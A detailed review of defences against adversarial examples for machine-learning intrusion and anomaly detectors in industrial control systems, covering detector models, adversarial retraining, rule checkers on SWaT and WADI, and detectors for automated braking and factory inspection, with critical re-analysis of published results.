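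The paper calls these scores detection rates and defines the term as recall, but they are almost certainly accuracies. It explains that some detectors scored only 50% because they classed almost every record as legitimate. Such detectors would have a recall near zero, but their accuracy would be about 50%, the same as random guessing, because half the test records were altered.

For the cross-attack test, Debicha and colleagues trained detectors on one attack and tested them on all four. These are the accuracies on NSL-KDD of the detector that copied only the first layer:

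| Trained on | Gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 99.57% | 84.06% | 50.95% | 70.61% |
| Projected gradient descent | 71.84% | 83.79% | 50.89% | 70.02% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 53.62% | 64.09% | 58.82% | 63.07% |
| DeepFool | 71.90% | 80.57% | 51.13% | 70.42% |
| All four | 94.38% | 82.12% | 58.13% | 69.48% |

The detector trained on gradient-sign attacks was nearly perfect against them and close to chance against Carlini-Wagner attacks. Its actual detection rate can be worked out, because all the test sets share the same clean records. On balanced data,

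$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{detection rate} + 1 - \text{false positive rate}}{2}$$

An accuracy of 99.57% means the false positive rate was at most 0.86%. Given that limit, an accuracy of 50.95% means the detector flagged only 1.9% to 2.8% of the Carlini-Wagner records.

Lack of training on the attack explains only part of this failure. The detector trained on Carlini-Wagner attacks still scored just 58.82% against them, and adding the other three attacks to the training data didn't help. The Carlini-Wagner method's changes may be too small for this detector to pick up. The score also depends on the traffic data, since the equivalent detector for CIC-IDS2017 scored 72.84% against the same method.

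Combining the three detectors hardly improved the results. Averaged over all combinations of training and test attacks on NSL-KDD, the individual detectors scored between 69.5% and 70.0%, and the best combined detector scored 70.7%. Debicha and colleagues conclude that the three detectors probably classified most records the same way.

### One detector for each group of features

Debicha and colleagues call that intrusion detector "serial" because its layers form a single chain. Their "parallel" detector has a separate network and defending model for each group of traffic features. It used nine groups for NSL-KDD and five for CIC-IDS2017.

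These defending models varied far more in performance than the serial ones. One of the nine for NSL-KDD averaged 50.23%, which is no better than guessing, while others exceeded 99% in some tests. Debicha and colleagues believe that most attacks concentrate on certain features, so some defending models rarely receive an altered value.

A majority vote is a poor way to combine the defending models because an attack can change features in only two of the nine groups. The other seven models may then correctly detect nothing wrong and outvote those two. With training on all four attacks, majority voting scored 80.29% on a mixed NSL-KDD test set, while the Dempster-Shafer rule, which takes each model's confidence into account, scored 96.21%. The Dempster-Shafer rule scored 95.99% on CIC-IDS2017.

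Against Carlini-Wagner attacks alone, the Dempster-Shafer combination scored about 89% on NSL-KDD, compared with 58% for the serial detector in the table. However, the two detectors were tested on different altered records. To attack the parallel design, the researchers computed a separate attack on each of the nine groups' networks, which may leave more traces than an attack on a single network.

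The parallel design also failed against Carlini-Wagner attacks when it hadn't been trained on them. After training on gradient-sign attacks alone, it scored 50.99% against Carlini-Wagner attacks on NSL-KDD and 51.11% on CIC-IDS2017. When trained on Carlini-Wagner attacks instead, it scored at least 89% against each of the other three methods on CIC-IDS2017, but only 54.28% against projected gradient descent on NSL-KDD. An operator therefore couldn't rely on training with the hardest known attack to protect against easier ones.

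Because the attacker in these tests doesn't know about the defence, none of the scores covers an attempt to evade it.

### MANDA and two other defending models

Wang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that MANDA, which flags inputs whose classification conflicts with their position in the data, achieved a detection rate of 98.41% with a false positive rate of 5%. They tested it on NSL-KDD and CICIDS traffic against three kinds of attack, using some intrusion detectors that only separate harmless from malicious traffic and others that also identify the type of intrusion. They found that attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time without MANDA.

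On a balanced test set, MANDA's figures would give an accuracy of 96.7%, close to the best parallel results of Debicha and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the attacks and protected models differed. At MANDA's false positive rate of 5%, a plant that checks one set of readings a second would get 4,320 false rejections on a day without attacks, or one every 20 seconds. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce them, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

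MANDA was still a reference point in 2026, when Kumar and colleagues tested their new attack against it and one other defence, Artifact. They first had to adapt Artifact to network traffic, because its designers had built it for images.

Pawlicki, Choraś and Kozik (2020) built a defending model that reads the protected network's activations. They trained an intrusion detector on part of CICIDS2017 and tried several ordinary classifiers on its activations. Alatwi and Morisset's (2021) review of 61 studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, reports that the best classifier reached a recall of 0.99. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, two iterative versions of it and Carlini-Wagner.

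That recall looks much better than the 84% to 86% that Debicha and colleagues measured for frozen layers, which also pass on what the protected network has computed. But the review doesn't give the false positive rate that goes with it, and a classifier that flagged every input would have a recall of 100%. The two studies also tested on different traffic.

Peng and colleagues built another defending model, which needs no examples of attacks, from a bidirectional generative adversarial network (BiGAN). In an ordinary GAN, a generator learns to produce artificial data while a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. A BiGAN adds an encoder that translates real data into the generator's internal code, from which the generator can produce an approximation of the original input. Peng and colleagues trained theirs on harmless traffic, then used the reconstruction error and the discriminator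 to find altered records and remove them before they reached the intrusion detector.

Alatwi and Morisset report how much of the intrusion detector's lost accuracy this recovered:

| Attack | Accuracy lost without the BiGAN | Accuracy regained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 60.46% | 11.85% |
| Projected gradient descent | 28.23% | 26.46% |
| Gradient sign with momentum | 46.5% | Unclear |

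If these are percentage points, the BiGAN undid nearly all the damage from projected gradient descent but only about a fifth of the damage from the simpler gradient-sign attack. Debicha and colleagues found the opposite order, with the detector trained on all four attacks doing best against the gradient-sign method. An attack that is easy for one kind of defending model to counter may be hard for another. This is an argument for combining detectors of different designs, though Debicha and colleagues combined only detectors of the same design.

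### Retraining a power-grid detector

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) tried adversarial training on data from a physical process. They chose it over a separate detector model because earlier research had found such detectors weak.

The data came from a scaled-down power system that Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built. It had two generators and four relays, each of which controlled a circuit breaker. Of the 128 values in each record, 116 are electrical measurements from four synchrophasor units, which measure the waves on the grid against a common clock, and the rest come from logs and security alerts. The attacks included false commands that opened a breaker, changed settings that disabled a relay, and false measurements that imitated a fault. The dataset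 has 55,663 malicious records and 22,714 harmless ones, which include natural events on the grid.

Anthi and colleagues trained two intrusion detectors, J48 and Random Forest. J48 is a single decision tree, which classifies a record through a series of yes-or-no tests, and Random Forest combines the votes of many such trees. They altered malicious records with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which looks for the values that most influence the output and changes only some of them. They computed the changes on a substitute neural network, so the simulated attacker needed access to the data but not to the target model.

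The experiments varied both the share of values changed and the size of the change. In the worst cases, Random Forest's F1 fell by 16 percentage points and J48's by 20. At most settings, though, altering the records raised Random Forest's score. An attacker who couldn't test the settings against the real detector could easily have made the malicious records more conspicuous.

The reported worst-case drop in Random Forest's F1 score is 16 points, but the printed worst-case score of 0.57 is only 10 points below the original 0.67. The counts of correct and incorrect verdicts give a score of about 0.51, which matches the 16-point drop, so 0.57 is probably a misprint.

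The same counts show a more serious problem, which is that the detectors often misclassified ordinary data. Anthi and colleagues altered only the malicious records, yet Random Forest raised a false alarm on 6,149 of 8,989 harmless test records, or 68%, and J48 on 59%. In cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hold back part of the training data as a test, the two detectors had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.87, compared with 0.58 for labelling every record malicious. On the separate test set, before any alteration, they scored only 0.67 and 0.66. The researchers split the data at random, so the cause of this drop is unclear, but it was larger than the drop caused by the attack.

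Anthi and colleagues then added a randomly chosen fifth of the most damaging altered records to the training data. Random Forest's score under attack rose by 2 points to 0.76, and J48's rose by 11 points, from 0.69 to 0.80. The 0.69 was J48's best score under attack before retraining, so its gain doesn't measure recovery from the worst case. Random Forest improved at every attack setting, but J48 improved significantly at only about 30% of them.

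Even these gains may be somewhat overstated. The researchers added altered versions of malicious records from the test set to the training data, then tested the retrained models on other altered versions of the same set, so the models may have trained on near-copies of some test records.

### Retraining against gradient-sign attacks

Jadidi, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems*, reported much larger gains. They trained a neural network with four hidden layers on Bot-IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, and on a dataset of readings from sensors that use Modbus, a common industrial protocol. They attacked the network with the fast gradient sign method, replaced 10% or 20% of the training records with altered ones, and retrained it.

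With 20% of the records altered, the reported recall on Modbus is 99.49% and the precision is 83.06%. But the record counts suggest that normal traffic was the positive class. The Modbus data have 17,476 normal records and 13,886 attack records. The test set is 30% of the total and contains 5,243 "positives", which is 30% of the normal records. The reported recall is therefore the share of normal records that the network correctly classified as normal.

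Counting attacks as positives instead gives the usual measures:

| Modbus test data | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.6% | 0% |
| Altered, ε = 0.2 | 53.3% | 8.5% |
| Altered, ε = 0.4 | 5.2% | 84.6% |
| Altered, ε = 1.0 | 4.9% | 100% |
| Altered, after retraining with 20% | 74.5% | 0.5% |

Retraining clearly helped, although the network still missed about a quarter of the attacks. On a version of Bot-IoT with equal numbers of attack and normal records, the retrained network correctly classified more than 99% of each type. The Modbus result with 10% altered records is unusable because the published counts are identical to those for 20%, but the published F1 is 0.04% instead of 90.53%.

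Jadidi and colleagues made the altered training records with ε = 1.0, a change as large as the entire range if each value runs from 0 to 1, as it does after the usual scaling. A network could learn to recognise such distorted records without becoming any better at resisting small changes. They also tested the retrained network only on altered records, so their results don't show how well it would handle unaltered traffic. They altered normal records as well as attacks, which explains the false positive rate of 100%. An attacker who wants to hide an intrusion doesn't need to alter normal records and may have no access to them.

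### Does a second model beat retraining?

Debicha and colleagues compared their defending models with adversarial training. For this comparison, they kept the original intrusion detector, trained a second one on equal amounts of clean and altered traffic, and counted a record as altered whenever the two disagreed.

Averaged over all combinations of training and test attacks, the pair scored 71.69% on NSL-KDD and 74.05% on CIC-IDS2017, while the purpose-built parallel defence scored 81.85% and 88.67%. These averages include cases in which the training data contained the test attack. In the 12 combinations where the attack method was unfamiliar, the pair averaged 66.6% on NSL-KDD and 68.7% on CIC-IDS2017, while the parallel defence averaged 71.5% and 83.4%, a lead of only about five points on NSL-KDD.

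It loses its lead against Carlini-Wagner attacks that were missing from training:

| Trained on | NSL-KDD: pair | NSL-KDD: parallel defence | CIC-IDS2017: pair | CIC-IDS2017: parallel defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 52.62% | 50.99% | 70.62% | 51.11% |
| Projected gradient descent | 58.65% | 51.07% | 70.24% | 51.29% |
| DeepFool | 57.59% | 52.69% | 78.89% | 75.43% |

The pair scored higher in all six cases, and by about 19 points in two of them. A likely reason is that the defending models learned the signs of particular attacks, whereas the retrained detector was still learning to recognise intrusions, which depends less on how the attacker alters the data. The pair's scores on NSL-KDD are still too close to 50% to be useful.

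Retraining can also fail against unfamiliar attacks. In one study that Alatwi and Morisset describe, adversarial training protected an intrusion detector against standard attack methods but not against FlowMerge, which blends malicious traffic with the features of a real flow from another class. They also cite studies in which retraining made a model less accurate on clean traffic. A separate defending model avoids this loss of accuracy, but any harmless input it rejects causes a similar problem for the operator.

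Engineers can also remove the features that an attacker can easily change. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this defence on CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic. According to Alatwi and Morisset, altering the duration of connections and the number of bytes and packets exchanged reduced the recall of three intrusion detectors from at least 0.93 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Adversarial retraining raised recall to between 0.49 and 0.60, and training without the altered features raised it to between 0.76 and 0.89.

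Removing features was clearly the better choice on recall alone. However, Debicha and colleagues cite other work by Apruzzese and colleagues in which removing them caused more false alarms on unaltered traffic, because the removed features had been useful. The loss could be worse for a plant, where an engineer can't sensibly drop the level reading from a model that guards a tank against overflowing, even if it is the reading that an attacker is most likely to change.

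These studies do not show whether adding a second model protects an intrusion detector better than retraining it, because none compares the two as complete defences. Debicha and colleagues measured whether their defending models recognised alteration, while Jadidi and colleagues measured whether a retrained model recognised altered intrusions. A fair test would attack the same detector in the same way under each defence, then count the altered intrusions caught, the unaltered intrusions caught, and the harmless records that cause an alarm.

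An intrusion detector may only need to recognise that a record has been altered. Anyone who disguises network traffic is probably malicious, so the operator can treat a rejected record as another alarm. Detecting the alteration isn't enough for a controller, which still needs a correct reading.

Engineers can also use both approaches, or add a fallback. *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness* (2023) combines a deep-learning intrusion detector, a detector of adversarial examples and a conventional machine-learning intrusion detector. Presumably the conventional detector can classify traffic when the deep-learning detector's output is in doubt. The operator would then have a classification for rejected traffic, but it could be wrong if the changes that fooled the deep-learning detector also fooled the conventional one. Anthi and colleagues' attack on power-grid detectors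 shows that this can happen, since they computed it on a neural network and it also worked against decision trees.

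## What happened when such a defence was tried on a water treatment plant?

In 2021, Jia and colleagues tried the two-model arrangement on data from SWaT and WADI. They altered the data to deceive an anomaly detector, then altered it further to satisfy SWaT's hand-written rules. Finally, they trained two defending models to tell altered data from unaltered data. They used recorded data, so the plants never responded to the false readings.

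### The detector and its attacker

The protected model is the researchers' recurrent network for predicting the plant's next state, with a CUSUM test on each sensor. At SWaT, it bases each prediction on 12 seconds of readings. The researchers trained the network on normal data, but they chose the CUSUM thresholds using the labels in the attack recording and then tested the detector on that same recording. Its accuracy before any deception, 89.40% on SWaT and 71.36% on WADI, is therefore probably higher than it would be on new attacks.

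Jia and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider who knows everything about the network. In their scenario, a small computer, such as a Raspberry Pi, sits between a PLC and its sensors and alters the readings before they reach the PLC, the rule checkers or the anomaly detector. Each of SWaT's six stages has its own PLC and local network, so the attacker would probably need a device in every stage to alter readings across the whole plant, as this attack does.

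The paper calls the alteration noise, but it is a calculated change, a single gradient-sign step that moves each sensor reading by 1% or 10%. Pumps and valves have only two or three possible states, so the noise switches them to a different one. During an attack on the plant, the noise shrinks the gap between predicted and reported values so that the detector raises no alarm. During normal operation, it widens the gap to cause false alarms.

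### Hidden attacks or false alarms?

Jia and colleagues tried four versions of the noise. In the table, "sensors" means the noise changed only sensor readings, and "all" means it also switched pumps and valves. The false positive rates are calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall.

| Noise | SWaT accuracy | SWaT detection rate | SWaT false positive rate | WADI accuracy | WADI detection rate | WADI false positive rate |
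|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.40% | 86% | 5% | 71.36% | 70% | 28% |
| Sensors, 1% | 52.38% | 53% | 49% | 52.85% | 65% | 55% |
| Sensors, 10% | 48.78% | 58% | 73% | 49.88% | 67% | 61% |
| All, 1% | 51.85% | 50% | 46% | 33.28% | 96% | about 100% |
| All, 10% | 28.84% | 84% | 78% | 32.23% | 95% | about 100% |

The strongest noise cut SWaT accuracy to 28.84%, almost entirely by causing false alarms. The detector still caught 84% of the attack records, only slightly fewer than without noise. On WADI, switching pumps and valves increased the detection rate because the detector flagged nearly every record as an attack. An attacker who wants to stay hidden does better with less noise. Changing SWaT's sensor readings by just 1% increased the share of missed attack records from 14% to 47%.

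Some of these false alarms are arguably not false. Jia and colleagues count a SWaT record as an attack when a sensor value lies outside the operators' acceptable range. By that definition, an alarm is false if the tank level is within its range, even when someone has tampered with every reading in the record. Most operators would want to know about the tampering. But if a detector raises an alarm on four out of five such records, operators can't use it to tell when the tank is really about to overflow, and they may stop trusting it.

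The labels also changed with the noise because the researchers recalculated them from the altered data. The published figures imply that attacks made up about 60% of the SWaT records without noise but only about 11% under the strongest noise. If the share had stayed at 60%, the detection and false positive rates under the strongest noise would give an accuracy of about 59%. That is still a large drop from 89.40%, but only half the reported drop.

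In another respect, the table may understate the danger. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), which also uses SWaT data, notes that projected gradient descent has consistently outperformed the one-step method on data from many sensors. So an insider with the same access could probably hide more than Jia and colleagues did.

### Getting past the rule checkers

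SWaT has a second defence that does not use machine learning. Adepu and Mathur derived 23 rules from the plant's design, and a rule checker raises an alarm when the data break any of them. Under one rule, if the first tank's level is at or below 500 mm, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later. Another requires both outlet pumps to be off two seconds after the level falls to 250 mm.

The rules caught 88.12% of the records altered with the strongest noise. Of the records caught, 71.28% broke the same rule, which requires two pumps to be off when a chemical analyser reads below 240. Seven of the 23 rules were never triggered. Most of the protection therefore came from a few rules that the noise broke by switching pumps at the wrong moment.

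Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to get past the checker. This type of search generates many candidates, keeps the best, recombines and varies them, and repeats. For each rejected record, it searched for the smallest change to the pump and valve settings that would satisfy the rules, leaving the sensor values unchanged. The simulated attacker couldn't read the rules and learned only whether each candidate passed.

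The resulting records passed the rule checker, and the anomaly detector's accuracy was still only 39.56%. Its detection rate was 76%, compared with 86% on unaltered data, and its false positive rate was about 66%. The attack hid some extra attack records, but its main effect was again to cause many false alarms.

The search needs many pass-or-fail results from the rule checker. In a running plant, each failed candidate would set off the checker's alarm, so the attacker would need a private copy of the checker or some way to query it unnoticed. An insider might have either, but assuming such access is a much stronger assumption than "black-box" suggests.

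A simpler attack might not need the search. Jia and colleagues observe that the rules depend mainly on the states of pumps and valves, and that a small change in a sensor value doesn't affect the result. They tested the checker only against the strongest noise. The 1% sensor noise hid far more attack records and doesn't change the pump or valve states, so it would probably have passed most of the rules without the search.

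### How much do rules catch in practice?

The 88.12% depends on both the quality of the rules and how conspicuous the noise was. Rules have a more mixed record against SWaT's recorded attacks, in which people spoofed particular sensors or actuators. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) derived rules automatically from normal data. Some link a pump or valve to the flow it should produce, and others link the change in a tank's level to the flows in and out.

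| Plant and rules | Recorded attacks covered | Normal records that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 5 rules | 12 of 35 | 0.21% |
| SWaT, 9 rules | 20 of 35 | 0.36% |
| WADI, 7 rules | 3 of 14 | 0.14% |

An attack counts as covered if more than 1% of its records break a rule. Nijsse and colleagues added the larger set of SWaT rules after the smaller one missed a ten-hour attack that drained water between stages, so the larger set's result benefits from hindsight. The data have one record every five seconds, so 0.36% of them is about 62 flagged records on a normal day. WADI did worst because it doesn't meter all of its consumers' demand, and without that, a tank's level can't be reliably checked against its flows.

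Other rules have done better. *INVARLLM* (2024) used a large language model to propose rules, tested them statistically, and caught 29 of 36 SWaT attacks and 13 of 15 WADI attacks. Its recall and F1 scores imply a precision of 100%, so the evaluation apparently counted no false alarms. An earlier audit by Cho and colleagues, cited by Nijsse and colleagues, found that automatically derived rules flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 SWaT attacks. Because results on the same SWaT recording vary this much, an operator can't assume that a rule checker provides any particular level of protection.

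Nijsse and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the rules and their tolerances. They wanted to keep tampered records out of shared training data, so they checked whole batches rather than live readings. The attacker kept the pump and valve states fixed and adjusted the sensor readings until they fitted the rules. With nine rules, the check let through 3 of 60 batches containing replayed attack data before the adjustment and 38 after it. In one adjusted batch, a flow meter read −62 m³/h, which a simple limit on each sensor's range would probably have caught.

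Like detectors trained on normal data, rules need upkeep. According to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of anomaly detection, adapting rules to a changing plant without weakening security is an open problem.

### Two models trained to recognise the noise

After showing that the attack could pass the rules, Jia and colleagues looked for a learned defence and chose the simplest design, a classifier trained on altered inputs. They built two classifiers, a neural network with three layers of 100 units and a random forest of 10 decision trees. Each took five or six minutes to train.

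Half of the records were original and half were adversarial. The researchers used 70% for training and 30% for testing. They trained each classifier separately on the four kinds of noise and tested every version on all four. The table gives the accuracies on SWaT, with the neural network first and the random forest second:

| Trained on | Tested on sensors, 1% | Tested on sensors, 10% | Tested on all, 1% | Tested on all, 10% |
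|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Sensors, 10% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.99 |
| All, 1% | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| All, 10% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Both classifiers were almost perfect on the noise they had trained on. But when trained on 10% sensor noise and tested on 1%, both scored 0.50, no better than chance. Their F1 score was 0.00, so they flagged essentially none of the altered records. An operator would have seen almost no alerts and no sign that the defence was failing. The attacker would only have needed to use less noise, without knowing anything about the defending model. Less noise was also better at hiding attacks from the anomaly detector.

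In the third row, both classifiers missed nearly all of the 1% sensor noise when the pumps and valves were in their true states, even though their training data contained the same noise along with switched pumps and valves. They had probably learned to detect unusual pump and valve settings, which are easier to spot, and to ignore the small shifts in the sensors.

Training on the weakest noise worked best. The random forest trained on 1% sensor noise scored 0.99 on all four kinds of noise, while the neural network dropped to 0.78 on one of them.

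On WADI, the random forest scored at least 0.99 in all 16 combinations of training and test noise. The neural network did equally well when trained on sensor noise alone. When its training data included switched pumps and valves, it again scored 0.50 on both kinds of sensor noise. The forest may have transferred better on WADI because each record has 121 values, compared with SWaT's 51, which gives the noise more places to leave a trace. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

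### Does the table support the conclusion?

Jia and colleagues conclude that their attacks are hard to detect in general unless they involve a lot of noise, but their table supports a narrower conclusion. On SWaT, the classifiers had difficulty detecting noise that was weaker than the training noise or affected different parts of the data. Weak noise isn't hard to detect in itself, since both classifiers detected 1% sensor noise with an accuracy of 0.99 after training on it.

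They also conclude that neural networks make less effective defences than "statistics-based" ones, by which they mean the random forest. The forest did transfer better overall, but it is also a learned model, and on SWaT it failed as badly as the network in the most worrying test, the transfer from 10% sensor noise to 1%. The comparison also covers only one small network and one small forest, too few to rank the two types of model.

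The most useful lesson for a defender is to include the weakest plausible noise in the training data. Jia and colleagues tested nothing below 1%, so how weak that should be is unknown. On SWaT, cutting the sensor noise from 10% to 1% hardly changed the damage to the detector's accuracy, so even weaker noise may well be effective too. They also didn't report a classifier trained on all four kinds of noise together, an obvious choice in practice.

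The table's most important omission is the attack that passed the rule checkers. It includes only noise from before the genetic search, even though the rule checker would have caught 88.12% of the records with the strongest noise. A defending model is most needed for the records that the rule checker misses. The search corrects the pump and valve settings that some of the classifiers seem to have relied on, so those classifiers might miss many of the records it produces. The forest trained only on sensor noise has a better chance of detecting them, because the search leaves that noise in place.

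The high scores also come from an easy test. With equal numbers of original and altered records, an accuracy of 0.99 still allows a false positive rate of about 2%, or more than 1,700 false rejections a day at one record a second. The researchers don't say how they divided the records between training and testing. If they did so at random, the training data included a record from one second before or after about nine in ten of the test records. The researchers also computed all of the noise against the recurrent network alone, so the test included no attempt to deceive the defending models.

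The study tested the defending models only by themselves, so it doesn't report how many attacks would have gone unnoticed with the anomaly detector, the rule checker and a defending model all running. The three could all miss the same records, or they could complement one another well, because switched pumps tend to break rules while small sensor shifts may be visible to a classifier.

### What later studies have added

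Recent studies have taken up related questions but haven't repeated this test. In the closest one on SWaT, *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), Mustafa, Khan and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples could replace real attack records in training. They applied the Jacobian-based saliency map attack to SWaT's attack recording, which produced 112,480 altered records. They added these to 410,400 normal records, trained three classifiers on the combined set, and tested them on the original attack recording.

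The random forest had an accuracy of 88% but detected none of the 53,900 attack records. Its published recall of 1.0 refers to normal records, all of which it classified correctly. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, detected up to 34,060 attack records, or 63%, with no false alarms. A single decision tree detected between 46 and 31,973.

Mustafa and colleagues present this as detection of previously unseen attacks. But the altered records in the training data came from the same attacks as the test records, which made the test easier than one on new attacks. The random forest detected no attacks here, although it was the better of the two defending models in Jia's study. The tasks differ, since this forest had to recognise ordinary attacks after training on altered ones. Its failure suggests that a model trained to recognise adversarial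 examples can't be relied on to recognise the attacks they came from.

Three of Jia's co-authors have since worked with Hu, Poskitt and colleagues on the problem that a defence is trained only once. In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025), an automated attacker and a detector take turns. The attacker searches for varied ways to disturb the system. After each attack, the detector trains on the data it misclassified and on stored examples of older attacks, so that it doesn't forget them. In a simulated chemical plant, the full method met its training target after 68 attack logs, compared with 224 for a version without these features.

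In the chemical simulation, the detector caught 89 of 103 unfamiliar attack runs and raised false alarms in 7. Three predictors, the same general type of detector that Jia and colleagues had deceived, caught all 103 but raised false alarms in 36 to 38. On a real robot arm, the detector caught 38 of 44 unfamiliar attacks without a false alarm, while the best predictor caught 14.

These results suggest that repeated training can help a detector recognise attacks it wasn't trained on, although the same automated attacker generated both the training and the test attacks. In the chemical simulation, the detector flagged only 36% of the individual attack samples. It succeeded on whole runs because a run needed only one sufficiently long stretch of consecutive warnings to be flagged, so it could miss a brief attack. The automated attacks were meant to disrupt the plant or stop the robot, whereas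 Jia's insider altered data to mislead a particular model.

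## Does it work for models that steer, brake or inspect?

If a car's braking system miscalculates a distance, the car may hit the vehicle in front, so a model that defends steering or braking has to react within a fraction of a second. Factory inspection and maintenance planning allow more time, because someone can recheck a part or an engine.

### An emergency brake in simulation

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020), Cai, Li and Koutsoukos tested a defending model for automatic braking in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle about 100 m ahead. The protected model is a neural network that uses camera images to estimate the remaining distance 20 times a second. A controller that learned to brake by trial and error receives this estimate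 and the car's speed, and is meant to stop the car 1 to 3 m short of the other vehicle.

On unaltered test images, the distance estimates were wrong by 0.40 m on average. The researchers used the gradient-sign method to push the estimates towards 100 m. In one run the error reached almost 20 m, and the car braked too late and crashed. They concede that such an attack may not be possible on a real camera.

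The defending model is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder produces a range of possible codes for each image, not just one, so the decoder can draw several slightly different reconstructions. The code also depends on the estimated distance. If an attack makes a nearby car seem far away, the decoder tends to draw a distant car, which looks very different from the camera image.

This avoids a weakness of ordinary autoencoders, which may hardly react when an attacker changes every reading by a tiny amount. Here, a tiny change to the image can cause a large reconstruction error if it causes a large error in the distance. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes an earlier version that used only the image.

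### From reconstruction error to alarm

Conformal anomaly detection turns these errors into alarms. It starts with a nonconformity score, which is higher the less an input resembles the training data. Cai and colleagues use the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. Before the system is used, they compute this score for a calibration set of normal images kept out of training.

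Each new score then becomes a p-value, the share of calibration scores that are at least as high. If 400 of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is 0.40. If only 10 do, the p-value is 0.01.

An engineer could set an alarm to go off whenever a p-value is 0.01 or below. About one normal image in 100 would then trigger it, provided the new images resemble the calibration set. At 20 images a second, that is a false alarm about every five seconds, so one low p-value is not enough evidence for the system to respond.

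It gathers some of that evidence from each frame by drawing N reconstructions and computing a p-value for each. The following formula combines them into one number, M, which becomes large when many of the p-values are small:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} u\,p_i^{\,u-1}\,du$$

The variable u serves only to average over different ways of weighting small p-values. A CUSUM test then adds up the natural logarithm of M over successive frames. Here are two invented frames with N = 5 and a slack of 6:

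| Frame | Five p-values | M | ln M | ln M minus slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.44 | −0.8 | −6.8 |
| Altered | 0.01 each | about 8,050 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Normal frames keep the total at zero. If the alarm threshold is also 6, the total exceeds it after three altered frames like this one. In the simulation, the altered images had p-values close to zero, and with the same settings, the alarm went off after an average of one frame.

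The mathematics behind M assumes that the p-values from a normal frame are independent. This is doubtful, because all N reconstructions are compared with the same image. If a harmless image is slightly unusual, its p-values will probably all be low. The CUSUM slack and threshold therefore have to be set by trial and error, and the calibration alone doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

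### Was the brake warned in time?

Cai and colleagues ran 100 normal approaches and 100 with an attack, using six combinations of settings. They report no false alarms or missed attacks in any of them. The average delay ranged from one to nine frames. At 97 km/h, a car covers 1.3 m per frame, so it travels about 12 m during a nine-frame delay.

The researchers stopped each run when the alarm sounded, so they measured how soon the detector reacted but not whether the car could still have avoided the crash, which also depends on the fallback.

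The evidence on false alarms is also limited. None occurred in 100 normal runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per run. One normal run in the paper lasts seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 100 runs amount to less than 12 minutes of driving.

Computing time limits how many reconstructions the detector can use. On a desktop computer with a graphics processor, it took about 19 ms per frame with five reconstructions, 38 ms with 10 and 77 ms with 20. A new frame arrives every 50 ms, so the detector would fall behind with 20 reconstructions, although the paper describes all three settings as fast enough. The braking system takes only about 4 ms.

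All the attacks used the same method and were meant to cause a large distance error, the kind this detector is best suited to find. None was designed to evade the detector, and the researchers leave such attacks to future work.

An alarm also doesn't always mean an attack. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) uses the same kind of detector to find conditions that differ from the training data. This may be an advantage for a brake, because a distance estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions even if nobody has tampered with the image. An alarm that could mean either is less useful to someone deciding whether to call the security team.

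### Inspecting shaver parts

A defending model has an easier task with a factory camera than with a car's camera. In a factory, the part, the lighting and the viewpoint hardly change, and a worker can check any part whose image the defending model rejects.

Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Beats Machine*, proposed the two-model arrangement for a Philips factory in Drachten, the Netherlands. One model would check whether someone had altered an image, and a second would judge the quality of the product. They tested the first model on 1,194 images of a decorative shaver part, some of them altered by projected gradient descent.

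They described each image in three ways: by features from a pretrained image network, a count of its grey levels, and its structural similarity to a plain white image. They then tried the classifiers CatBoost and logistic regression, which learn from labelled examples, and k-means, which needs no labels and sorts the images into two groups, each around its own centre.

The measure of success was 2 × |0.5 − AUC|, where AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered image a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. It ranges from 0, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which is perfect separation. K-means scored 1.0 in all nine tests, while neither classifier scored above 0.023.

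The near-zero scores probably reflect an error in the experiment or its evaluation, so they aren't evidence that trained classifiers fail at this task. K-means with two groups separates the data with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Logistic regression also draws a flat boundary, and it learns from the correct labels. If k-means can separate the images perfectly, logistic regression should come close.

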